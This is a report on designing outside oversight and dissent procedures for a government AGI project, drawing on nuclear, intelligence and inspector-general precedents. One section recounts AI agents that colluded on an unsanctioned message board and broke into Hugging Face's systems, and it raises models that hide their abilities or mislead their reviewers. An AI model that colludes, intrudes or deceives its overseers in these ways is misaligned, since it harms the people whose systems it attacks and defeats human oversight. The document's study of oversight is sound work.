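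The dispute over access stayed settled for about three years. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had no refusals to report to Congress. By January 2026 it was complaining of delays, and in July it listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". Some of these refusals followed a memorandum of March 10, in which the department again claimed the power to decide what the board had jurisdiction to see.

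The refusals took several forms:

- The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that makes nuclear weapons, stopped board staff from listening to a regular call about safety at its sites. It sent them the slides, which left out some of what people said.
- The agency cut passages from reports on the Nevada test site because they did not concern defence nuclear facilities.
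- It withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at the Pantex plant in Texas. It said the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".
- It paused its help with a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. Stray electricity from a tester could be very dangerous. The board could not carry out the review.

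The department has an arguable case on some of these points. The board's authority covers defence nuclear facilities, and the Nevada site also does other work. Officials may also speak less frankly about unfinished plans when an outsider is listening. But the board has to take the department's word that the missing passages were irrelevant. The law seems to favour the board, since it allows refusal on only two grounds, and a disagreement over jurisdiction is neither of them. Neugeboren was still reporting on the dispute in November 2026, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

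The director of an AGI project would have more chances to make this argument. The director could say that reviewers of model safety had no business with an intelligence operation that used the model, or with a training run in another compartment. So the law should let the reviewers decide what is relevant and require the director to sign any refusal. It should also set a deadline after which an unanswered request counts as refused. The nuclear safety board already reports long delays to Congress as "constructive" denials, but only after waiting months for documents.

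### Empty seats

The board has also lacked a quorum since January 2025. It needs three of its five members to exercise its full powers. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that Patricia Lee became the only member when the acting chairman's term ended in October 2025. She was still the only member in August 2026, according to a Seattle Times article quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026).

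GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that Congress had barred most members from staying on after their terms, in the same defence law that strengthened the board's access. A president could then empty the board by nominating no one, without dismissing any members. The Spokesman-Review reported GAO's warning that after a year without a quorum, the board could offer little more than non-binding advice.

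Before the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum, its departing chairman delegated some powers to the staff, including the power to require reports from the Department of Energy. Some department officials then said they had not answered certain requests because the board had no quorum. The board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on one. In July 2026 the board suspended publication of many of its routine safety reports (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*, 2026), so outsiders also lost a source of information.

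The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members hold clearances, reviews counterterrorism programs, including secret ones, to see whether they respect privacy. In 2014 its majority found that the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. Congress ended the collection in 2015, though by then Edward Snowden's leaks had made the program notorious and an appeals court had ruled against it. The board later lost its quorum when members were dismissed.

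In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign and then dismissed them, leaving a single member. The law limited each party to three of the five seats but did not say when a president could remove someone. Two of the three sued. In May a federal judge ruled that their dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Trump also dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, after the commissioner spoke up for its independence. It was the first such dismissal in the commission's history, according to Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*.

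A president has little to lose by leaving seats on an advisory board vacant, and may even avoid some trouble. But the project would need approval from the board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. If the law said that no model could pass a checkpoint without a quorum, a president in a hurry would have to fill the seats. The president might still choose loyalists, but the Senate would at least have a chance to question them. Letting members serve until their successors arrived would also keep the board from emptying as terms ended.

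### Whether anyone has to answer

The energy secretary must answer the safety board's recommendations but can reject them. The department rejected one about the Savannah River site in South Carolina, where workers handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board feared that an earthquake followed by a fire could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. After the rejection, the board required the department to report each year on its own safety improvements there. The report due in April 2026 had not arrived by July.

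A duty to reply can keep an issue under discussion after a rejection, but only while someone is willing to enforce that duty. It also creates a record that the secretary received the warning, which may matter after an accident.

The 1990 Drell panel had no lasting powers but a more receptive audience. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine the safety of American nuclear weapons: Sidney Drell of Stanford; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three knew the weapons field well, so officials couldn't dismiss them as naive.

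The panel reported that new three-dimensional computer models had shown some weapons to be less safe in an accident than their designers had thought. Many warheads still lacked "insensitive" high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. The panel was worried about a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert, because a fire on the runway could scatter plutonium. It was also worried about the Navy's new Trident II missile, whose warheads sat around a rocket motor filled with a propellant that could detonate.

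Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had taken the short-range missile off alert bombers in June 1990, six months before the panel reported, after the heads of the weapons laboratories raised concerns. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert as the Cold War ended. But the Navy kept the Trident's propellant and the less safe explosive in its newest warhead. Changing them would have been expensive. The panel helped bring safety to the attention of Congress, but the changes the government made were easy or ones it had other reasons to make.

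The panel's report was harder to ignore because it was published in unclassified form and the committee that had asked for it controlled money for the weapons. If an AGI project's reviewers wrote only a secret report for the director, the director could file it away without acting on it. Project leaders should have to answer each recommendation in writing by a fixed date, and the reviewers should write the unclassified summary themselves.

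### What OpenAI let outsiders see

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited in outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also described the terms of their review, which OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let them publish.

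The review's terms were narrow. OpenAI set the period it covered, June 26 to July 13, and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The reviewers could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread, or whether the planned repairs were adequate. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both matters were out of scope. The small set of questions did help the reviewers publish within a month, while people were still deciding how to respond.

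METR has separately described what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*), and the reviewers had some of those things.

| What METR says investigators need | What the reviewers had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No use of the internal model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents; OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either |
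| Complete transcripts, or a way to rebuild the events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training records for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI gave the reviewers more access than it had to. It first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, the reviewers pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. A less willing host could have let the first draft stand. Until their third visit, the reviewers had misunderstood a term used throughout the agents' messages.

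The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the reviewers gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. Reviewers of a national project would face the same problem if security rules allowed them to use only the project's own AI.

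OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from its general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private report. The reviewers stated at the top that the company had not removed anything important that the text did not mention. A classified review could do the same. Officials would decide what was secret, and the reviewers would state whether the cuts had changed the meaning.

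METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its reviewers admitted that, while drafting, they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. If companies wouldn't grant this, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents. Reviewers would then have a legal right to investigate and would not depend on being invited back.

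In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training instead of reconstructing its behaviour afterwards from logs, and they would learn whom to ask. But they would need the company's permission to stay, and after a year in the same offices they might come to see problems much as the company's staff did. Rotating some of them each year would help, but it would remove people who had only just learned how the company worked.

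On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor, internal controls and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as a way to "self-police" AI development. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor cannot use it to compel a company to hand over a log or act on a finding.

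The White House can at least criticize a company that breaks such a promise. In a national project, the government would be promising something about its own conduct, and the president could end an embedded reviewer's work by revoking the reviewer's clearance.

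## Recording dissent so that it reaches the decision

The people most likely to notice a flaw in a safety case are the engineers and evaluators who work with the model every day. Some of them will disagree with the finding their superiors send up. A recorded dissent is a disagreement that someone writes down, keeps and sends on with the majority finding.

A dissent procedure can inform leaders that a competent person disagrees, require someone with authority to answer the objection, and create a record of who was warned and when. Many procedures do only one of these. For example, if a memo is locked in a safe, investigators can find it later, but leaders don't learn of the objection in time to act. A phone call informs the director but leaves no record and may get no answer. For AGI, the record matters less than usual because an inquiry can't undo a catastrophe. It still has some value beforehand,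 since officials who know that a warning is on file may take more care.

### Dissent between agencies

American intelligence agencies have argued in writing for decades. A National Intelligence Estimate usually takes shape like this:

1. A senior analyst at the National Intelligence Council prepares a draft with help from the agencies.
2. Representatives of the agencies go through it line by line and try to agree.
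3. An agency that can't accept a judgement writes its own view, and the council prints that view in the estimate under the agency's name. Analysts call this "taking a footnote", although many dissents now appear in the main text.
4. The heads of the agencies approve the whole document, including the disagreements.

A president who reads the estimate learns who disagrees and why, and historians can later check who was right. But nobody has to answer the dissent. For example, the majority left the State Department's doubts about Iraq's aluminium tubes in the text without answering them.

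The right to dissent also belongs to the agency rather than the individual analyst. The State Department's bureau could object in 2002 because its chief backed its experts. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who thought there were 600,000 enemy fighters in Vietnam, could not record his dissent in a footnote after his own director had accepted the military's lower count. A national AGI project with a single evaluation team would have the same problem, because the head of the team could settle every disagreement before the report was sent out. Individual evaluators would therefore need their own right to dissent.

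### Standards and an ombudsman after Iraq

Congress tried to repair the system with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act required the new director of national intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis, make someone responsible for checking the quality of finished reports, and appoint an official, who became known as the analytic ombudsman, to hear analysts' complaints of bias or politicization.

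The director's office set out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain why a judgement has changed since the last report. The directive also defines words of probability, such as "likely", which means a chance of 55 to 80 percent. An AGI project could adopt most of this unchanged. Evaluators who had to explain every change of judgement could not easily move from "we can't rule out deception" in March to "no evidence of deception" in June without saying what they had learned in between. But the rules apply to analysts, and a president's aide who summarizes the report doesn't have to follow them.

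In 2020, analysts complained about how the intelligence agencies were reporting on foreign interference in the presidential election. The ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, sent his findings to the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2021, two months after the election. He found that analysts of Russia and analysts of China had used different standards, that senior officials had altered or delayed some of the reporting on Russia, and that some China analysts had held back because they disagreed with the administration's policies. Zulauf could examine a complaint and describe what had gone wrong, but he could not correct a report, and he worked for the director whose office he was criticizing.

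### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to a policy without going through the ambassador or official who supported it. Under the channel's long-standing rules, which forbid reprisals, an employee sends a message to the department's policy planning staff, who acknowledge it within a couple of days, pass it to the secretary of state and other senior officials, and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days.

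In April 1971, 20 American officials in Dhaka used the State Department's new Dissent Channel to protest against their government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed their message. President Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post.

The channel worked better in July 2021, at least as a procedure. According to The Wall Street Journal, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up its evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later testified that he had read their message and replied. Kabul fell on August 15, about a month after they sent the message. The officials had reached the right person and got an answer, but they were objecting to the pace of a withdrawal the president had publicly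 committed to.

Congress then spent almost two years trying to read the message. The department argued that diplomats would stop writing frankly if they expected politicians to see their dissents, and it gave way in 2023 only after a House committee chairman threatened to hold Blinken in contempt. The department's worry was reasonable. An AGI project would have to choose between keeping dissents private, so that staff may write more freely, and letting outsiders use them. It could compromise by sending outsiders the text without the writer's name.

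Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels of this kind, which mainly make leaders aware of a disagreement, from procedures meant to resolve it. Agencies tend to use resolution procedures for technical disputes. She wants one for the AGI project because the most important dissents there would probably be about whether a model is safe. She thinks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the best example.

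### How the nuclear regulator settles disagreements

The NRC calls a formal objection to one of its established positions a "differing professional opinion". In a directive on these objections, the NRC (2023) set out the following procedure:

1. An employee or contractor first raises the disagreement informally. If that fails, the person files a written statement of what the agency's position is, why it is wrong and what could happen if nobody changes it.
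2. A program manager checks that the objection qualifies and may try to broker a quick settlement.
3. The agency appoints a panel, normally of three. The chair usually comes from a different office and may not be the filer's boss or the boss's boss. One member comes from a list that the filer can supply.
4. The panel agrees with the filer on a summary of the dispute, then investigates and writes a report. Its recommendations aren't binding.
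5. A senior manager decides, and explains the decision to the filer in writing.
6. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves. A contractor can't.

The agreed summary in step 4 makes it harder for managers to answer an easier question than the one the filer asked. The panel must also ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives, so a junior engineer with a grudge gets the same hearing as anyone else.

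The weak point is step 5, because the senior manager who decides is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a dispute in which the agency had let a reactor run for up to 62 days with only one emergency diesel generator available. Staff objected, and the director of the agency's reactor office decided whether they were right. The Union, an advocacy group often critical of the NRC, also points out that the filer's nominee is always in the minority, because a panel has at least three members. That matters less, since a panel with a majority chosen by the filer would hardly be impartial. The filer and the manager could each pick one member and let those two pick the chair, as parties to an arbitration often do.

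### What the regulator's figures show

Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 objections in the ten years from 2004. The agency had decided 24 of them, and one filer had withdrawn. It did not report how often an objection had changed its position, which is what someone copying the procedure would most want to know.

Nine of the 12 filers who still worked at the agency answered a survey about the process. All nine said managers had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision, and six had received an award. The answers are encouraging, but the survey left out filers who had quit, and those who felt badly treated would have been more likely to quit.

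*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review, reported broad agreement among interviewees that the agency would keep its dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. Harrison also noted that nobody can count the disagreements that staff settle informally, and that having a formal procedure may be one reason managers listen earlier, which seems plausible. But if an AGI project gave its evaluators a respectful hearing and never changed course, its staff might be content but its risk of disaster would be no lower.

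A 2000 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General noted that the agency's reviews of the program in 1987, 1989 and 1994 had each found that staff still feared reprisals. In 2014, three quarters of the participants in another NRC survey said they had received poor performance reviews after raising objections, and only 32 percent said managers had fully considered their views before deciding, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The inspector general's office substantiated several of the claims about performance reviews.

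The agency then studied reprisals and released a redacted copy of the study in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). Its staff found that fear of reprisal might be keeping colleagues quiet, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. Lochbaum (2018), writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, read the same material much less charitably. He cited a 2015 survey in which only 68 percent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 percent had heard of someone suffering a negative reaction within the past year. By contrast, the study counted only about five reports of reprisal in three years.

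These findings are compatible, because a few well-known cases of reprisal can silence many people, and someone too frightened to object will never have a reprisal to report. The NRC works mostly in the open, with a staff union and outside groups that collect complaints. If about a third of its employees were unsure or afraid, the share inside a special access program would probably be higher.

The other old complaint is delay, and Harrison confirmed it from the agency's tracking data. Until this year, the NRC aimed to decide an objection within 135 business days and an appeal within another 77. Together these come to about ten months. An AGI project might train and replace two or three models in that time.

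In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target for a first decision on an objection to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Congress and President Trump had pressed the agency to work faster. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough. Staff who handle an objection will now work on nothing else until they finish. The agency had tried the faster approach only twice, on a related procedure, and averaged 7.5 days.

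Reviewers will also rank objections by their importance for safety and give more resources to the important ones. A regulator with half a century of reactor records can probably do this sensibly. In an AGI project, the dispute would often be about how dangerous the model is, so an official who ranked an objection as minor would already have taken a side in the dispute.

### Copying the procedure for an AGI project

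Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar three-person panel for the AGI project. Its members would have the right technical expertise and, ideally, sit outside the dissenter's chain of command. She suggests drawing them from the internal audit team. Contractors could use the panel as well as government employees, and a dissenter who lost could appeal. A surrogate could speak for the dissenter throughout to keep the dissenter's name hidden.

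The project's panel would need to hear objections earlier than the NRC's, which hears them only against positions the agency has already adopted. Under the same rule, an evaluator could object only after the board had approved a model, when it might already be running. The NRC has a separate "non-concurrence" process for documents still in draft, and that process suits a checkpoint better. The panel should hear the objection before the board votes, and the board, not the manager who wrote the safety case, should decide any appeal.

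She is right to want the surrogate, since fear has kept people from using other channels. But a surrogate gives less protection than it appears to. At the NRC, the surrogate is a manager or the head of the dissent program, who knows who the dissenter is and relays messages. The procedure doesn't cover fully anonymous objections. In a small compartment, the contents of a dissent may also give its author away. If only five people have read a log, a dissent about it has five possible authors, and their boss probably knows which of them has been complaining.

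When the NRC released its study of reprisals, it blacked out some survey results because so few people had filed objections that readers might work out who had answered what. Lochbaum, who had obtained the missing page from a source, thought this excuse was bogus because the survey had been anonymous. He may have been right about that page, but the leaders of an AGI project would know exactly who had access to what, because the access list is the basis of their security.

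One way round this is to require every evaluator to submit a short private opinion before each checkpoint, giving the probability that the model is unsafe and the main reason for that estimate. The surrogate would collect the opinions and pass on the disagreements without names. Nobody would have to decide to become a dissenter, and a frightened evaluator who kept quiet would be breaking the rules. The surrogate would need access to every compartment that the evaluators had, and the board would have to make the appointment, since a surrogate whom the director could remove would be no protection.

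### Overruled on evidence he could not see

Brian Jones ran the section of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In September 2002 the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq. Jones and his experts thought the draft overstated the certainty that Iraq was still making chemical weapons. They also distrusted how it presented the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

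Jones's superiors told him that a new intelligence report had removed the doubts about production, but it was so sensitive that neither he nor his chemical weapons expert could read it. Jones could not argue with a document he had not seen, so he put his reservations in a formal memo. The government published the dossier a few days later with the claims in it.

The memo did not change the dossier, but it was very useful afterwards. In 2003 Lord Hutton investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who had talked to journalists about the dossier, and Jones testified about his objections. A second inquiry, under Lord Butler, reported in July 2004 that the experts should have seen the secret report. Britain's foreign intelligence service had withdrawn the secret report a year earlier because its source was unreliable. The officials who had relied on it were mostly more senior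 than Jones, but they knew less about chemical weapons.

There was a respectable argument for keeping the report from him, since a new source inside Iraq could have died if word had got out, and every extra reader added to that danger. But somebody with the right expertise needed to read it before officials used it to overrule the specialists. An AGI project would have many chances to repeat this mistake. An evaluator who suspected a model of hiding its abilities might be told that results in another compartment had settled the question. If those results came from the model's builders and the evaluator could not see them, the evaluator could not judge whether they were sound. The project should allow secret evidence to override a dissent only after the dissenter, or a panel member with the same expertise, has read it.

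### An official whose job is to disagree

Israel tried to build disagreement into its military intelligence service. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack that the service had judged unlikely. Its analysts had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so they explained away the troops on the border. After an official commission investigated the failure, military intelligence set up a review unit to argue against the prevailing view. Israelis often call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems true". It can send its papers directly to senior commanders and political leaders, without going through the analysts it disagrees with.

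On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The prevailing theory this time was that Hamas did not want a major war. The Israeli press has reported that the review unit warned senior officials beforehand that this might be wrong. In an internal inquiry published in February 2025, the army concluded that its intelligence directorate had misjudged Hamas for years.

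A more specific warning of Hamas's October 2023 attack came from someone who had not been assigned to dissent. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year in advance. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, wrote that a recent Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. Israel had a unit with direct access to senior leaders and an analyst with strong evidence, but no rule that would have sent those leaders her evidence along with the colonel's reasons for rejecting it.

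It is easy to see how officials get used to a unit like this. If it argues the opposite of every assessment, most of its warnings will be wrong, and a busy general can treat the latest one as the unit doing its job. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested a related idea in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They had small groups discuss a problem in which one member took a minority position, and compared four versions:

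| Who disagreed | What the others knew |
|---|---|
| A sincere dissenter | The person believed the minority view |
| An assigned devil's advocate | Nothing about the person's real opinion |
| An assigned devil's advocate | The person really agreed with the assigned view |
| An assigned devil's advocate | The person really disagreed with the assigned view |

The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than the groups in any of the other three versions. The third row of the table is surprising because the assigned role still seems to have weakened the effect, even though the advocate believed the argument and the others knew it. In a companion experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that listening to a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for what they already believed.

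These were short laboratory discussions with nothing at stake, and the measure was the quality of people's ideas, not whether a group avoided a disaster. Charles Schwenk, however, pooled the earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people generally decided better after a devil's advocate had criticized an expert's recommendation than when they simply received the recommendation. So a project with no sincere dissenters should still appoint somebody to look for flaws in the safety case, but it should not treat that person's objections as a substitute for asking the evaluators what they think. Sincerity also guarantees very little when the recipient is free to file the warning away, as the colonel's reply shows.

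### The terms a dissent rule needs

A dissent should appear on the first page of the finding, beside the conclusion it disputes, and its placement matters more than its length. In 1967 Walt Rostow could remove Helms's note of protest from the list of good news because it was on a separate sheet. If several evaluators object for the same reason, they can share a paragraph to keep the page readable. If they object for different reasons, the reader should see each reason, because three unrelated doubts about a model are more worrying than one doubt that three people share.

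Every summary must also include the dissent, even in slides, spoken briefings and the few lines that reach the president. Officials will always need to shorten a 200-page safety case, and they will be tempted to cut the minority view first. So dissenters should summarize their own views in advance, in perhaps 50 words, and nobody should be allowed to pass on the conclusion without that summary. In 2002 this rule would have made it much harder for the CIA to leave the State Department's and the Air Force's dissents out of its public paper on Iraq. That paper made the case against Iraq look more certain than the secret estimate did.

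Somebody with the power to change the decision should reply to the dissent by a fixed date before the board votes, identifying the claim they reject and the evidence against it. "We have considered your concerns" would not count. According to Harrison, managers at the Food and Drug Administration's drug center already have to explain in a memo why they decided against a recommendation. For an AGI project, ten working days might be long enough for most disputes, judging by the NRC's new targets. If the deadline passed without a reply, the checkpoint should stay closed. An obstructive evaluator could then cause some delay, but only until the project's leaders wrote an answer, and if they can't answer the objection in that time, they probably shouldn't be passing the checkpoint.

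Finally, the dissenter should lodge a copy outside the project on the day of filing, with an official whom neither the director nor the president's staff can order to destroy it. John McCone burned most copies of the survey of the Bay of Pigs, and a modern director could do the same by deleting a file. If the text is too secret to leave its compartment, the project could send out a digital fingerprint instead, which is a short code calculated from the document. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the text would produce a different one. The fingerprint would prove that a dissent had existed and that nobody had rewritten it. It could not restore a deleted dissent, so at least one person outside the project would still need the clearance to hold the original.

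## Inspectors general and protected complaints

An inspector general could be the outside official who keeps the original of a dissent. Inspectors general work inside American agencies, audit and investigate them, and report to both the agency head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) gives their purpose as preventing and detecting waste, fraud and abuse. A large department that took on an AGI project would already have an inspector general, but how freely that official could examine the project would depend on the department.

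### Powers on paper and in practice

In 2010 Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community, which has 18 parts, including the CIA and the NSA. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* gives this official power to:

- question any employee or contractor of an intelligence agency;
- go directly to the records of the programs under review, even in a compartment, since secrecy alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse;
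- subpoena documents from companies and private citizens, though not from government agencies;
- report to Congress twice a year, and immediately after failing to get important documents or to settle a serious dispute with the director of national intelligence.

The second of these powers would help an evaluator whom the project director had left off an access list. But the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes how limited it can be in practice. The office has no technical means of opening most records held outside the headquarters of the Director of National Intelligence. Its investigators have to ask the agency concerned, and the people who answer may be the suspects or work closely with them. The office reported substantive delays in getting information between October 2025 and March 2026. An inspector general for an AGI project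 would need a working login to the project's training records and logs from the start.

An inspector general's subpoena power would be more useful if a company built the models under contract, because the inspector general could demand the company's documents and ask a court to enforce the demand. If government employees built them, the inspector general would have to rely on cooperation.

Expertise is a bigger problem. The law calls for an inspector general with ability in fields such as accounting, law, management or investigation. In the same six months, the office completed 11 investigations and fully confirmed the allegations in two. One involved contractors who bought fake project-management certificates, and the other an employee who promoted a private business on a top secret computer. This work is necessary, but it is poor preparation for judging whether a model is hiding its abilities.

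### Who may stop an inquiry

The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* generally bars the head of a department from stopping an inspector general's audit, investigation or subpoena. It covers many departments, including Energy and Commerce. Congress made exceptions for agencies with many secrets. The Congressional Research Service (2008) counted six agency heads who can block this work under the main inspector general law, including the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the attorney general. Separate laws for the CIA and the intelligence community include similar powers.

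| Where the project sits | Who may stop an inquiry | When Congress learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy or Commerce | Nobody in the department | Does not arise |
| Defense | The secretary, to preserve national security interests | The inspector general reports it within 30 days; the secretary may take 30 more to give reasons |
| CIA | The CIA director, to protect vital national security interests | The director gives reasons within 7 days |
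| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | The director, on the same grounds as at the CIA | The director gives reasons within 7 days |

The Pentagon's rule is the broadest. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* puts the secretary of defense in control of any audit or investigation that requires access to intelligence matters, sensitive operational plans or anything whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Almost every document in a secret AGI project would fit one of these descriptions. The secretary may also bar the inspector general from seeing the information, and Congress might wait 60 days to learn why.

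At the CIA, Congress would hear within a week. The U.S. Code also lets the CIA's inspector general send the intelligence committees comments on the director's reasons. However, the director has to share those reasons with the inspector general only as far as protecting sources and methods allows, so the inspector general might have to comment without having read them in full.

The Energy Department would therefore be the safest place for a project in this respect. It is also a realistic choice, since it already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and the Genesis Mission. But a president who disliked scrutiny could choose the Pentagon and give a plausible military reason. Congress could remove that incentive by stating in the project's founding law that nobody may block its inspector general's work, whichever department runs the project.

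Congress did something similar in 2008, when it created a special inspector general for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and barred State and Defense Department officials from stopping the inspector general's audits and investigations. Much of the work concerned military spending in a country at war.

Some power to block inquiries is arguably justified, because an audit might expose an undercover agent. A law could let the head of a different agency postpone an inquiry for a few weeks and require immediate notice to Congress. However, leaders will rarely need a formal power to obstruct an inquiry, because they can delay it by replying slowly to requests for documents. Unlike a formal block, a slow reply doesn't leave a written record or alert Congress.

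### A special inspector general with technical staff

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that neither an ordinary inspector general nor GAO would have the expertise to test how an AGI project manages its risks. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, modeled on those for Afghanistan and for the bank bailout after the 2008 financial crisis. The office would employ people who can evaluate advanced models, perhaps from organizations such as METR, and risk managers from other dangerous industries. It would also serve as the project's internal audit team.

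The case for a special office is strong. A department's inspector general oversees thousands of other programs and could reasonably assign two auditors to the AGI project and include it in next year's audit plan. A special office would work only on the project and could also ask Congress for its own computing power.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people know both AI and auditing. The project would also need such people for its board, risk monitoring team and evaluation staff, and the companies pay better than any of these groups would. If there were only enough experts for one good team, a project would do better to put them in the evaluation team, which sees a model before the decision, and let the inspector general borrow a few for particular inquiries.

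Her design also gives the office too many jobs, since its audit team might supply the panel that hears staff dissents. A dissenter who thought the panel had behaved improperly would then have to complain to the same office that supplied it. The panel's members should come from outside that office.

A special office also depends on what the leaders choose to measure. For years the Afghanistan inspector general published the American-led command's discouraging estimates of how many districts the Afghan government controlled. In 2019 the command stopped making the estimates, saying they were of limited use for its decisions. The inspector general could report this but had no other figures to publish. An AGI project's leaders could likewise drop a test that kept giving bad results, so the inspector general should have the power to order tests as well as read their results.

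### Twenty-one days to reach Congress

An intelligence employee who wants to tell Congress about a serious problem, without breaking the secrecy laws, can file what the law calls an "urgent concern". The term covers a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, as well as lying to Congress about one and punishing somebody for an earlier complaint. The procedure in the U.S. Code works like this:

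1. The employee gives the complaint to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it is an urgent concern and appears credible. If so, it goes to the director of national intelligence.
3. The director has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may take it to the committees directly, but must first tell the director and get instructions on how to do so securely.

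The employee can't challenge any of these decisions in court, but the law allows the employee to tell committee members that a complaint exists and when it was filed, so the members can at least ask for it.

Three weeks is quick by government standards but could still be too slow for an AGI project. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones. If the inspector general and the director used all their time, a complaint filed on the first day of that wait would not reach Congress until after the wait had ended.

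Few complaints reach the committees. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven in the six months to March 2026 and forwarded none. It found that three did not qualify and that two came from people with no right to use the procedure. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open. Some complaints were clearly not the kind Congress had in mind, such as a grievance about an employment case. In another case, more evidence arrived after the 14 days had run out, and the office left open the possibility of a wider inquiry. Seven cases are too few to show whether the office is too strict.

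A safety complaint from an AGI project might fail because an urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity, and training a model at an Energy Department laboratory may not count as one. The project's founding law should list its training, testing and use of models as valid subjects for a complaint.

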